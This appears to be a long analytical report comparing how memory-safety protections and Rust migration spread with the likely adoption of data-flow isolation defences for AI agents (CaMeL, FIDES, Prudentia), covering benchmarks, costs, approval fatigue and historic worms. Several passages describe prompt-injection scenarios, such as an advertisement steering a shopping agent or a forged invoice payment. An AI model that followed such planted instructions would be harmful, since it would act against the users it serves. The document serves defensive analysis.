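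Some of the work has moved to start-ups. Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, left Google DeepMind and now runs a company that builds security tools for agents, according to the notice for Shumailov's talk *Is it even possible to defend AI agents against attacks in practice?* (2025).

Data-flow isolation first shipped quickly compared with memory protections. CaMeL appeared in March 2025, and Microsoft shipped FIDES as an option 14 months later. Non-executable memory, the fastest of the memory protections, took about two years to get from PaX to an early shipment in OpenBSD. This comparison overstates FIDES's progress, though, because OpenBSD protected its users without any work on their part, while FIDES is an experimental option in a developer toolkit and protects users only after a developer labels the data and turns it on.

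## Measuring the cost in speed, money and lost function

Data-flow isolation usually adds model calls to a task, and it prevents an agent from doing some tasks at all. Both drawbacks affect how soon vendors will turn it on. Szekeres and colleagues found that the limit for wide adoption of memory protections was roughly a 10% slowdown. Some people in the industry wanted less than 5%, and the rules of a Microsoft contest for new defences supported that view.

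### How firm the 10% rule is

Researchers measure overhead by running the same programs with and without a protection and comparing the times. The slowdown from extra checks can be hard to see in programs that spend much of their time waiting for a disk or a network, so Szekeres and colleagues recommended also testing programs that keep the processor busy. The figures below come mostly from the developers of each protection, who used different machines and test programs, so small differences mean little.

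A shadow stack keeps a second copy of every return address. Write Integrity Testing limits which objects each instruction may write to. SoftBound records the bounds of every pointer and checks them at each use. Baggy Bounds Checking pads objects to standard sizes so that the program can look up their bounds faster.

| Protection | Average slowdown | Worst case | In wide use by 2013 | Compatibility problems |
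|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable memory | 0% | 0% | Yes | Programs that compile code while running |
| Stack canaries | 0% | 5% | Yes | None |
| Shadow stack | 5% | 12% | No | Error handling |
| Randomised main program (32-bit) | 10% | 26% | No | Needs relocatable code |
| Write Integrity Testing | 10% | 25% | No | Precompiled libraries |
| Control-flow integrity (Abadi) | 16% | 45% | No | Precompiled libraries |
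| Baggy Bounds Checking | 60% | 127% | No | None |
| SoftBound | 67% | 150% | No | Precompiled libraries |

The protections in wide use slowed programs by about 0% on average, so these figures fit a limit of 1% as well as one of 10%. Speed also can't explain every failure, because the shadow stack and Write Integrity Testing were within the 10% limit and still unused. Both had compatibility problems.

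Baggy Bounds Checking is better evidence that speed matters, because it had no listed compatibility problem and still did not spread. The best evidence comes from randomising the main program's address, because the slowdown changed while the protection stayed the same. Most Linux distributions left main programs at fixed addresses to avoid the 10% slowdown on 32-bit processors. The slowdown is much smaller on 64-bit processors, where programs can refer to data by its distance from the current instruction, and Ubuntu turned randomisation on there in 2016. Speed was therefore probably a cause of late adoption, alongside compatibility.

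New hardware can also bring a protection's slowdown under the limit. In 2013, Szekeres and colleagues considered only software defences because they thought it unrealistic to add new features to processors. Two years later, Oracle shipped a processor with memory tagging. *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)* (2026) found that tagging on Arm's chips mostly slows programs by less than 10%, though the slowdown can reach 43%. *Optimized Memory Tagging on AmpereOne Processors* (2025) reports a slowdown of around 5% for typical data-centre work.

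Some of the remaining overhead is avoidable. On Ampere's server chips, Linux applied tagging overhead to all of the kernel's memory operations because a passage in Arm's specification was ambiguous. The overhead also depends on the workload. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026) found that tagging on such a chip slowed memory writes but not reads, because the chip fetches the tag together with the data. Tagging provides only part of SoftBound's protection, but hardware support made that part fast enough for Apple to turn on by default.

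### What agent defences cost

Most of the stronger agent defences would fail a 10% test. Wang and colleagues found that 33 of 41 published defences need extra computation, and 18 of those call an additional language model. Some guardrails are slow too. Task Shield, in which a second model checks each action against the user's request, took 3.1 times as long as an undefended agent. Simple changes to the prompt changed running time by about 6% or less. *The Price of Safety* (2026) found that four defences against planted text in an agent's long-term memory added between 0% and 4.5% to its token use, even when used together.

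A defence may be fast only because it stops tasks early. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Progent, which checks tool calls against model-written rules, took 79% as long as an undefended agent because it stopped many tasks before they were complete. On the AgentDojo benchmark, *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) measured Progent at 1.2 times the undefended time and another defence, DRIFT, at 7.3 times.

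CaMeL, which plans a whole task before reading any outside data, is usually reported to complete 77% of AgentDojo tasks, against 84% without the defence, and to use about 2.8 times as many tokens. Other researchers got much worse results. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini completed 30% of the tasks, against 64% for an undefended agent, and used 7.4 times as many tokens (6.09 million against 0.82 million). *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports 30.9% against 61.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its tests let CaMeL retry a failed plan only three times instead of ten, but the paper says CaMeL's own designers reported only about 35% in the same setting.

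The choice of model probably explains most of the gap between 77% and 30%. CaMeL's privileged model has to write a correct program without seeing the data, which is harder for a weaker model. If so, the loss in completed tasks should shrink as models improve, even if CaMeL itself stays the same.

Failed tasks also use tokens, so the token multiple understates the increase in cost per completed task. That cost is multiplied by the token multiple times the ratio of the completion rate without the defense to the rate with it. For the usual CaMeL figures, this is 2.8 × 84/77, or about 3.1. For the *AgentSys* figures, it is about 16.

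The extra security can be small in these tests. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that plans first and can also apply information-flow rules. Turning the rules on cut its completion rate on AgentDojo from 53% to 29%, while the attack success rate fell only from 0.4% to zero.

### Tasks that change as they unfold

AgentDojo may make isolation look more practical than it is, because most of its tasks suit a fixed plan. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as needing a plan that changes along the way. Costa and colleagues used a different criterion, and their percentages imply about 20.

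Li and colleagues built AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Every task requires the agent to change its plan. For example, an agent might start to buy something and then find that it has to log in and fetch a code from the user's email. Every task also includes at least one helpful instruction from an outside source, so an agent that ignores all outside instructions will fail. The average task takes 7.1 steps, about twice as many as in AgentDojo. The table gives results for agents built on GPT-4o.

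| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PIGuard, an input classifier | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL also completed no tasks with the three other models in the main comparison. This result follows almost directly from the benchmark's design, because every task requires a change of plan and CaMeL's plan cannot change. It shows that CaMeL can't do such tasks, but not how common they are in real work. The test instructions also required agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which is how an isolated agent usually continues after a rule blocks it. PIGuard's result shows that a guardrail can lose nearly as much function when it can't distinguish a helpful instruction from a hostile one.

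*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer defence that did much better on the same benchmark, AgentDyn. With Qwen3 235B, an open model, it completed 61% of the tasks and no attacks succeeded. The software stores everything the agent reads and does in database tables and tracks which records each value came from. If the user wants to buy the same shirt again, a rule can require the product number to match the shirt in the order history. An advertisement may persuade the agent to add diet pills to the cart, but their product number fails the check.

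Task completion depended heavily on how the software responded after blocking an action. Ending the task at the first violation reduced completion by 36.2% compared with no defence, and a generic warning reduced it by 10.5%. A message explaining which rule had failed and where to find an acceptable value increased completion by 6.5%. All three versions stopped nearly every attack. Poor error handling may therefore cause much of the loss of function that seems to come from isolation, and vendors can fix it without weakening the rules.

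These results depend on good rules. Another language model wrote a separate set for each task, working from examples the researchers had corrected. When one document contained both an attack and information the agent needed, the software used a model to check whether the text contained instructions, so part of the defence was a guardrail. The researchers tested the defence against one standard attack and did not adapt the attack to it.

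Hu and colleagues recovered lost function in a similar way. In Twin Agent, one agent reads an untrusted bug report and sends hints of up to 100 characters to a second agent, which can change the code. With GPT-5.2, the pair fixed 62.5% of the bugs, compared with 61.2% for an undefended agent and none for a version that allowed no hints. The pair cost about twice as much to run. No standard attack succeeded, but an adaptive one worked in 11 of 232 cases, and the design has no formal guarantee. Longer hints helped the second agent fix more bugs but also gave attackers more opportunity.

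*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) concludes that rearranging a group of agents can recover only part of the lost function. Recovering the rest requires a way to release restricted data safely. The designs that keep the most function let some untrusted text through and rely partly on a model to judge it, so vendors that adopt them will get less than the full guarantee.

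### Why lost tasks may matter more than tokens

If a memory protection slows an operating system by 67%, every program on the machine runs slower, and the owner can recover the speed only by buying a faster machine. Protecting an agent mostly adds to the bill for running it, and the alternative is often to pay a person to do the work. Delay matters when a user is waiting, but much less when an agent works overnight.

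Suppose a task would take a worker 15 minutes at $40 an hour, so completing it is worth $10, and an undefended agent uses 50 cents of tokens. If a defense multiplies the token cost by 2.8, it adds 90 cents. If it also lowers the completion rate from 84% to 77%, the lost work costs another 70 cents per attempted task. With *AgentSys*'s figures, the extra tokens cost $3.20 and the lost work about $3.35. If token prices fell by 90%, the extra tokens would cost only 32 cents, but the lost work would still cost about $3.35. Cheaper tokens could reduce the overhead for agents, as new processors did for memory tagging, but agents still couldn't complete tasks that the design forbids.

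A strict rule can also do more harm than good. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a test of a payment rule like the one in the invoice example. Without the rule, two current models, including Claude Fable 5, resisted every attack. With it, completion of ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 80% because the rule blocked one legitimate first payment to a new recipient. The test used only 20 combinations of task and attack, and the attack was a standard one that Li and colleagues suspect newer models have seen in training. The models might not resist a new attack as well.

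Isolation compares better with ordinary agents when human approvals are counted. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that deterministic defences can cut task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, but they argue that this comparison is unfair because it lets the undefended agent take consequential actions freely, while many real products require the user's approval first. When the researchers required approval for every consequential action, an ordinary agent built on o3-mini needed about 48 approvals to get through the benchmark. FIDES, which requests approval only when an action breaks a rule, needed about 19 and completed a similar share of the tasks. With no approvals, FIDES completed 50% of the tasks and the ordinary agent completed 24%.

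That saves about 0.3 approvals per task. If each approval takes $2 of a worker's time, the saving is about 60 cents per task. This covers a rise in token cost to 2.8 times the original on any task that first used less than about 34 cents of tokens. The saving disappears if the alternative is a guardrail that approves actions automatically, such as Claude Code's auto mode.

### An illustrative break-even case

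Suppose a company's agents face 1,000 hostile attempts a year, and each has a 0.1% chance of getting past the guardrails. The company should expect one successful attack a year. It spends $100,000 a year on models, and isolation would multiply that by 2.8, adding $180,000. If isolation stops every attack and loses no tasks, it pays for itself only if one successful attack costs more than $180,000. More generally, the break-even loss per attack is

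*L* = (*B*(*m* − 1) + *V*) / (*N* × *p*),

where *B* is the model bill, *m* the token multiple, *V* the value of the tasks lost in a year, *N* the number of attempts and *p* the chance that each succeeds. The formula assumes that the company that pays for the tokens also bears the loss.

Each row below changes one assumption. The last two rows assume that the agents' completed work is worth $1 million a year without isolation.

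| Assumption changed | Added cost per year | Attacks prevented per year | Break-even loss per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $180,000 | 1 | $180,000 |
| 10,000 attempts | $180,000 | 10 | $18,000 |
| 0.01% success rate | $180,000 | 0.1 | $1,800,000 |
| 12.8% success rate | $180,000 | 128 | About $1,400 |
| $10,000 model bill | $18,000 | 1 | $18,000 |
| Token multiple of 2 | $100,000 | 1 | $100,000 |
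| Token multiple of 7.4 | $640,000 | 1 | $640,000 |
| Isolation stops only half the attacks | $180,000 | 0.5 | $360,000 |
| Completion falls from 84% to 77% | About $263,000 | 1 | About $263,000 |
| Completion falls from 53% to 29% | About $633,000 | 1 | About $633,000 |

The break-even loss depends most on the attack success rate. The 12.8% rate, from Gray Swan's stronger attacker against Fable 5.1 with probes, is close to a worst case. Lowering it to 0.01% changes the break-even loss by a factor of more than 1,000, while the model bills and token multiples in the table change it by a factor of about 36. A forecaster would therefore learn more from a good estimate of how often real attacks succeed than from a more precise measurement of overhead.

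Preventing a single forged invoice would not justify isolation for this company. At $1,200 per theft, isolation would have to prevent 150 thefts a year to break even, which at a 0.1% success rate means 150,000 attempts. A stolen customer database could easily cost more than $180,000. Average losses also don't show how much worse a bad year could be. If attempts are independent and one is expected to succeed each year, there is about a 37% chance of no successes in a given year and a 26% chance of two or more. A company that could not survive a large loss might reasonably pay more than the break-even amount for isolation, as people do for insurance.

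The company could also isolate only its riskiest work. If payments account for 5% of its model bill, isolating them would add $9,000 a year. If payments also accounted for nearly all the possible losses, the break-even loss would fall to about $9,000. Containment costs even less because a sandbox needs no extra model calls, though it may block some legitimate connections. On cost alone, vendors can afford to turn on sandboxes widely now, while data-flow isolation makes most sense for a few high-risk actions.

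## Measuring the work for developers and users

A protection that runs fast can still take a lot of work to adopt, because someone has to edit code, learn a language, write rules or answer prompts. The shadow stack and Write Integrity Testing, for example, were fast enough for wide use but had compatibility problems. Similar work could delay the adoption of isolation for agents even if tokens cost almost nothing.

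### Why compatibility mattered so much

Szekeres and colleagues list three kinds of compatibility that a practical protection needs. Source compatibility means programmers can use the protection without editing their code. Binary compatibility means a protected program still works with libraries nobody has rebuilt. Modularity means developers can compile and protect each library separately.

Szekeres and colleagues say that most industry experts considered it impractical to port or annotate source code, and they themselves regard even minimal manual effort as too much. The need for this work held back Cyclone and CCured.

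SoftBound shows why binary compatibility is hard. It needs no annotations and keeps each pointer's bounds in a separate table. Suppose a protected program passes a pointer to an unprotected library, which changes it to point to a different buffer without updating the table. SoftBound then compares the new address with the old bounds and halts a correct program. Companies will not ship a protection that crashes working software. On Windows, developers could not solve this by rebuilding the system libraries, because Windows protects those files from changes. PointGuard, which encrypted every pointer in memory, had neither source nor binary compatibility, and Szekeres and colleagues name that as the main reason it failed.

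Developers can choose from many add-on protections for C, but combining them causes new problems. *Beyond Single-Vulnerability Evaluation* (Laramore, Spracklen and Jadliwala, 2026) tested several together. Checked C, a Microsoft extension in which programmers declare the bounds of arrays, does not handle use-after-free bugs, so a developer needs a second protection for those. Adding HWASAN, an error detector that tags memory, made programs crash immediately because the two handle memory in conflicting ways. Combining Checked C with a special memory allocator instead covered five of the six categories of memory error. But Rust was faster than protected C in seven of nine benchmarks, and the protected C programs took up to 4.5 times as long. The comparison favours Rust for new programs but does not include the work of moving existing programs to it.

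### What practitioners told researchers

Between November 2023 and September 2024, a US university group held three day-long meetings about software security with people from companies and government agencies. There were 39 places across the three meetings, and the organisers published only unattributed summaries. The meetings are therefore better evidence of which obstacles exist than of how common each one is.

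*S3C2 Summit 2023-11* (Zahan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) reports that engineers at the 2023 meeting said they already understood the technical case for safe languages, but that senior managers were harder to persuade. A rewrite takes money and staff now, while the benefit is preventing an attack that might never have happened. Participants called a safe language a straightforward choice for a new project but found it hard to justify rewriting a core library, especially one with no urgent flaw. Some suggested presenting security together with better performance, so that managers would see a benefit as well as a demand.

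*S3C2 Summit 2024-08* (Miller, Enck and colleagues, 2025) reports that in August 2024 some government staff wanted to move to Rust but had no reliable translation tools, and translating by hand often cost too much. Rust is also hard to learn, which makes it harder to recruit and train developers. Even small changes can be slow, because some government review boards take six to nine months to approve an updated library.

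To get around these obstacles, participants at the September 2024 meeting wanted tools for using Rust and C++ together, so that teams could migrate gradually, and project templates that make the secure option the easy one. They also preferred automatic security fixes to notices that developers had to act on themselves (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2025, *S3C2 Summit 2024-09*).

### Android left its old code alone

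Google's Android team had already taken the gradual route. Around 2019 it began moving new development to memory-safe languages and left most existing C and C++ code in place. This required Rust and C++ code to call each other safely, so Google invested in tools for that and gave the Rust Foundation $1 million.

The strategy works because most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code. Google treats a vulnerability's lifetime, from its introduction until someone fixes it, as exponentially distributed. If the mean lifetime is *τ* years, the share of vulnerabilities still present after *t* years is

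e^(−*t*/*τ*).

With a mean lifetime of 2.5 years, half of vulnerabilities are gone after about 1.7 years, and 13.5% remain after five. Five-year-old code therefore has about 7.4 times (e^(5/2.5)) fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code, if both started with the same number per line. Google based this estimate on Android and Chromium. Lifetimes from a 2022 study of open-source software give a factor of 3.4, which implies a mean lifetime of about 4.1 years.

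Suppose a team has added the same amount of C++ every year for decades. If vulnerabilities have a mean lifetime of 2.5 years, 86% of the remaining ones are in code from the last five years. With the longer lifetime, the figure is 71%. Rewriting a 20-year-old module would therefore be a lot of work for little gain, while switching languages for new code would remove the main source of new bugs.

These lifetimes are measured only for vulnerabilities that somebody found. Old code can look safer than it is if researchers have stopped examining it, and cheap AI auditing could find flaws that should be nearly gone according to the decay law.

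Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 and below 20% in 2025. Their number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025).

Rust also seems to have made development faster. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spend about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes and need about 20% fewer revisions. Among medium and large changes, the team undoes Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes. Participants in the 2023 meeting wanted to show their managers this kind of benefit.

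### How much of this Rust caused

The numbers come from one company, which chose where to use Rust. Vander Stoep compares changes of similar size by Google's own Android developers, many of whom write both Rust and C++. This rules out some explanations, but the Rust work may still have been easier. A Rust change may belong to a new, self-contained component, while a C++ change of the same size may alter old code that many other parts depend on. Changing that old code is more likely to break something, whatever the language. A stronger test would assign similar components to the two languages at random, or at least compare the same engineers on similar work.

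The fall in vulnerabilities also looks too large for the change of language to explain alone. If Android had added no C or C++ after 2019, a 2.5-year mean lifetime would imply about 30 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2024 (223 ÷ 7.4 ≈ 30), and the slower decay would imply about 66. Google projected 36 for the full year, even though its programmers had kept adding C++ throughout and had added more C++ than Rust until 2023. Google suggests that its parallel work to make the old code safer may have helped.

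The memory-safety share fell partly because the number of other vulnerabilities rose. The figures imply about 70 of these in 2019 and about 114 in 2024. If the number had stayed at 70, the share would have fallen to 34% instead of 24%.

The claim that Rust reduces memory errors in new code is still well supported, because the compiler rejects most of them and few have been found in Android's Rust code. The number found will probably rise as people look harder. Bae (2026), in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, reports that Microsoft researchers used AI to find memory errors in Rust's own standard libraries, including some that ordinary safe code could trigger. The evidence that Rust makes programmers faster is weaker because it comes entirely from comparing Rust and C++ code changes.

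### What AI translation costs in 2026

In 2024, government staff complained that they had no reliable translation tools, but that is now largely out of date for programs of several thousand lines with good tests. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a system that translated six C programs into Rust with no unsafe blocks. Each translation passed all of the original program's tests, took about 28 to 90 hours, and cost about $460 to $1,780.

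One of the six was a version of awk, a text-processing language, with 6,332 lines of C. Translating it cost $714, or 11 cents per line. Translating bc, a calculator language, cost 6 cents per line. If a programmer who costs $800 a day could translate and test 100 lines a day, the same work would cost $8 per line, roughly 70 to 130 times as much.

Costs vary with the style of the code. In *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (2026), the translation step cost under $3 for simple libraries but $88 for one that relied heavily on macros, which generate C code from templates. Each later round of testing and repair cost between $7 and $37.

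These systems still depend on language models for the translation itself. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, written for a US defence research programme on converting C to Rust, notes that nobody has a deterministic tool that can translate any C program into safe Rust. A developer therefore has to check each result, and passing the old tests verifies only the behaviour those tests cover.

Google's rewrite of giflib, a C library for reading GIF images, shows what thorough checking involves, even for a library of only about 3,000 lines. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* presents the project as a way to remove memory vulnerabilities from code that other software depends on. According to the Taiwanese news report *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (何, 2026), Google's Gemini model wrote the Rust, but engineers had to correct how it managed pointers, particularly where Rust met existing C code. They then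 compared the two versions on more than 30 million real GIFs and ran 200 million automated tests with unusual inputs over six days.

The tests exposed two faults in the original C. One was a memory error that an earlier patch had introduced, which fits Google's finding that recently changed code is the most dangerous. By the time outside researchers reported the same error, Google had replaced the C version in its own systems. The Rust version was about as fast as the C. With Rust providing the protection that isolation had provided, Google also removed the sandboxes around image decoding, which shortened the slowest responses.

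Much larger migrations have also succeeded, though the best-known ones did little for memory safety because the old code was already in memory-safe languages. GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says a rewrite of this size was not affordable before AI agents. It took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests (batches of changes for review), according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). That averages 6,250 lines of Rust per pull request, which is a lot for a person to review closely. Anthropic moved the service through which developers use Claude from Python to Rust. Smith (2026), in *Anthropic’s Rust Rewrite Shows Where the Real Work in AI-Driven Migrations Lives*, concludes that generating code is becoming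 easier than proving that it works.

Bun, a program for running JavaScript, is a more relevant case because its old language, Zig, lacks Rust's guarantees. AI agents converted its 535,000 lines to Rust in 11 days, according to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026), a survey on a small technology blog. The survey also lists Linux, Windows, Android and Git as projects that are keeping their C code and adding Rust alongside it.

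A translated program also needs someone to maintain it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of the file-transfer tool curl, pointed out in November that his project had fixed more than 200 bugs in a little over three weeks and that none of the new Rust copies had those fixes. "Will these clones keep up?" he asked, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. A project's own maintainers can avoid this problem by adopting the Rust version, but then they have to learn Rust.

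AI has therefore removed most of the labor of writing the new code, but people still have to test it, connect it to old C and maintain it. A manager who rejected a rewrite in 2023 because it would take a team two years should ask for a new estimate. For very large C and C++ systems, it is probably still better to follow Android's approach and use AI to convert a few exposed components, such as image decoders.

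### The equivalent work for agents

An agent's tool calls already pass through ordinary software, so a developer can add checks there without retraining the model or rewriting the tools. Software that sits between two existing components like this is called middleware. A sandbox around an agent's commands is similarly easy to add. Data-flow isolation can also be added as middleware, as in Microsoft's FIDES, but someone has to specify which data to trust and which actions matter.

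To supply that information, a developer has to label each data source and give each tool a policy, which is similar to annotating C source code. Many tools from other companies supply no labels, which creates a problem similar to binary compatibility. Modularity is also difficult, because two individually protected CaMeL agents can still pass an attacker's instruction between them.

Ready-made policies considerably reduce the developer's work. Kolluri and colleagues argue that the two basic FIDES policies, on trusted actions and permitted recipients, are enough for most practical cases. The developer then only has to sort tools into those that take consequential actions, those that send data out, and those that are always safe.

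The researchers tested this on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent uses imitation versions of the code-sharing site GitLab and the discussion site Reddit. They classed seven of the agent's 12 browser tools as consequential, including clicking and typing, and the other five as harmless, including scrolling. They marked everything users had written on the sites as untrusted. Their agent, Prudentia, resisted every attack and never needed a person's approval. Attackers diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site.

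The result shows that a narrow task can require little policy-writing. However, the only user tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, and neither requires an agent to act on what other users have written. The researchers also knew which parts of each page came from users, but on the open web an agent would encounter sites where nobody had labelled those parts.

No single party has all the information needed to write the rules. The company that makes a payment tool knows that the tool moves money, the customer's finance department knows which suppliers it pays, and the user knows whether today's payment is intended. Anthropic already lets administrators control which folders Claude Cowork may open. Vendors will probably classify their own tools, while administrators maintain lists of accounts and recipients and users handle the exceptions. Vendors can classify a tool once for all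 customers, so defaults for their own tools should arrive well before good rules for everything else an agent can use.

AI can write both code and policies, but policies are harder to check. Google could test its Rust version of giflib by running the C version on the same images and comparing the results. A company that asks a model to write payment rules has no earlier program that always gives the right answer. The company can replay past payments to find rules that are too strict, but those payments may not include any examples of the fraud it wants to prevent.

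### Approval fatigue

Rules that are too strict cause approval prompts, and Claude Code's users approved about 93% of the prompts they received. According to Anthropic, users developed approval fatigue within weeks of launch, paying less attention to each prompt as the number grew.

The 93% approval rate alone does not show that users are careless. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of all requests. The decline in attention is more worrying, and the most important measure for security is the share of *harmful* requests that users approve.

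Adding a sandbox to Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84%, because Claude no longer had to ask before doing things the sandbox already confined. Of 1,000 prompts, 160 would remain. If one of the original 1,000 was for a harmful action and still appears, the user has to spot one in 160 instead of one in 1,000. If the sandbox's rules allow that action, though, the user may never see a prompt for it. The sandbox is off by default, so only users who turn it on get fewer prompts.

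Experienced users let Claude act without approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt it more often while it works. They seem to prefer to watch for trouble rather than approve each step. Anthropic warns that this approach depends on users noticing when the agent goes wrong, which gets harder as its commands become more complicated or when several agents run at once.

The time a prompt takes may matter less than the interruption. Zahan and colleagues report that one company found that confirming their identity took developers about 8 seconds per code submission. At ten submissions a day, that is 80 seconds. Yet developers often reject checks on every change, even when they only have to touch a security key. A vendor that measures the burden of approvals by the time they take will probably underestimate how many users will try to turn them off.

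### Counting how often an agent needs a person

In February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues proposed scoring defences by how rarely they need a human. Their first measure adds up the approvals needed across all the tasks an agent completes. Their second, the task completion rate at *k*, is

TCR@*k* = (tasks completed with at most *k* approvals) / (all tasks).

TCR@0 is the share of tasks that an agent completes entirely on its own. The table shows results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini model. Only the ordinary agent in the first row has to ask before every consequential action.

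| Agent | Approvals needed on completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia runs on top of FIDES and enforces the same rules, but it gives its model the labels and policies so that the model can look for a plan that complies with them. With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals to FIDES's 36.8, though it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). Better planning can save users work without weakening the rules, much as clearer error messages did for other defences.

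Prudentia also lets users vouch for a whole document, so if an email lists ten things to do, one approval replaces ten. This improves the score but may not improve security. A user who approves each action separately may notice that the seventh pays a stranger, while a user who vouches for the whole email has to spot that line in advance. The researchers assume that users always decide correctly, so their measure doesn't capture this difference in risk.

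The total number of approvals also leaves out failed tasks, so an agent could lower its total by failing every task that needs approval. TCR@0 avoids this problem, but an agent with no protection would do well on it because it never asks for approval. A fair comparison would hold security constant and count both approvals and the hours developers spent on labels and policies.

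## Judging which incidents change what vendors ship

A serious attack may lead a vendor to reconsider a protection it had put off because of the cost or work involved. But people often credit attacks with changes that were already under way. It is reasonable to say that an attack caused a shift if the vendor made a dated decision afterwards, the people who made it gave the attack as a reason, and a workable protection already existed. If no such protection exists, an attack can still bring in research funding, but it can do little to change the next release.

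Executives can also use a famous attack to justify a plan they already had, so what they said at the time deserves more weight than what they recall on its anniversary.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, a program by Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, began copying itself across the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. It spread partly through a buffer overflow in fingerd, a program that answered queries about a machine's users, and it destroyed no files. Press accounts put the number of infected computers at 6,000, but *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes that this figure was extrapolated from a single university. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly estimated 1,000 to 3,000, with losses between $100,000 and $10 million.

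Within four weeks of the worm, a programmer had described two of the protections that later became standard. Torek (1988), in *Insecure hardware*, pointed out that the worm could not have run its code from the stack if the processor had blocked the execution of data, a protection now called non-executable memory. He added that it would be easy to shift each program's stack by a random amount, which is a simple form of address randomisation. Windows turned on the first by default nearly 16 years later and the second just over 18 years later.

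Nobody in 1988 could make that decision for everyone. Universities and agencies ran their own machines, and several companies sold versions of the Unix operating system. Berkeley, which distributed one version, published fixes within two days, but GAO found that several vendors reportedly still had none more than a month later. One vendor said it had to prepare about 12 versions of every fix and that distributing one could cost millions of dollars.

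The worm led the US defence department's research agency to set up CERT, a team that coordinated responses to emergencies but had no authority over vendors. GAO dates CERT's creation to mid-November, while Spafford, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, attributes it to a separate break-in on 29 November. GAO's date is probably better, because its staff interviewed the officials involved within months.

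After the Morris worm of 1988, vendors kept writing software in much the same way. In 2003, Spafford, who had helped to fight the worm, traced more than a quarter of reported flaws to buffer overflows and called it "appalling" that companies still shipped them. The worm had exploited a flaw in fingerd, which used a C function that reads input without checking its length. That function stayed in the C standard until 2011.

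### Code Red, Nimda and the Gates memo

In 2001, the worms Code Red and Nimda attacked IIS, Microsoft's web server. *Get Secure, Stay Secure* (Cherry, 2001) reports that a senior analyst at the research firm Gartner then advised companies to consider alternatives to IIS. Unlike in 1988, one company controlled the vulnerable software and stood to lose customers.

On 15 January 2002, four months after the Nimda worm, Bill Gates told all Microsoft employees to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. In the memo, reprinted in full in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), he mentioned "highly publicized computer viruses" alongside the terrorist attacks of September 2001, but named no worm. His main concern was whether customers would trust .NET, the company's new platform for internet services. Ten years later, Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of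 Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012) named Code Red and Nimda among the attacks that led to the memo. In BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012), a member of Microsoft's security response team recalled that the two worms had pushed the team "to the breaking point".

More than 8,500 Microsoft engineers stopped other work for two months to examine Windows code, and the effort had cost over $100 million by July, according to Olavsrud (2002), in *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing*. Most of the effort went into finding bugs rather than building protections that would work when a bug remained. The worms were not the only cause of the pause, since Microsoft borrowed the idea from its .NET team, which had stopped its own development after finding serious bugs.

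The worms may also have helped get stack canaries into Microsoft's products. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the security engineer Michael Howard says the worms made the C++ compiler team start thinking about defences the compiler could add automatically. StackGuard already existed, and Microsoft added its own version in 2002. That fits all three conditions, but the evidence for the link is Howard's recollection 20 years later. The new compiler also came so soon after the worms that some of the work may have begun before them.

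### Blaster and Windows XP Service Pack 2

The Blaster worm began spreading on 11 August 2003, seven months after the Slammer worm. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in July, but many owners had not installed it. *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (Bekker, 2003) reports that within three days Steven Lipner, the company's director of security strategy, said new copies of Windows XP would ship with the built-in firewall on. XP had included the firewall since 2001. Russ Cooper, a longtime critic of Microsoft, said the company had never before changed the defaults of an existing product.

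A larger set of changes took almost a year. On 9 October, Microsoft (2003) announced protections, including some against buffer overflows, that would work "even if patches do not yet exist or have not been installed". It planned to ship them in XP Service Pack 2 in the first half of 2004. It released the service pack to computer makers on 6 August, 361 days after Blaster appeared (Microsoft, 2004). Besides the firewall, the service pack turned on canaries and non-executable memory for Windows' own programs. CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004) warned users that it might interfere with some software.

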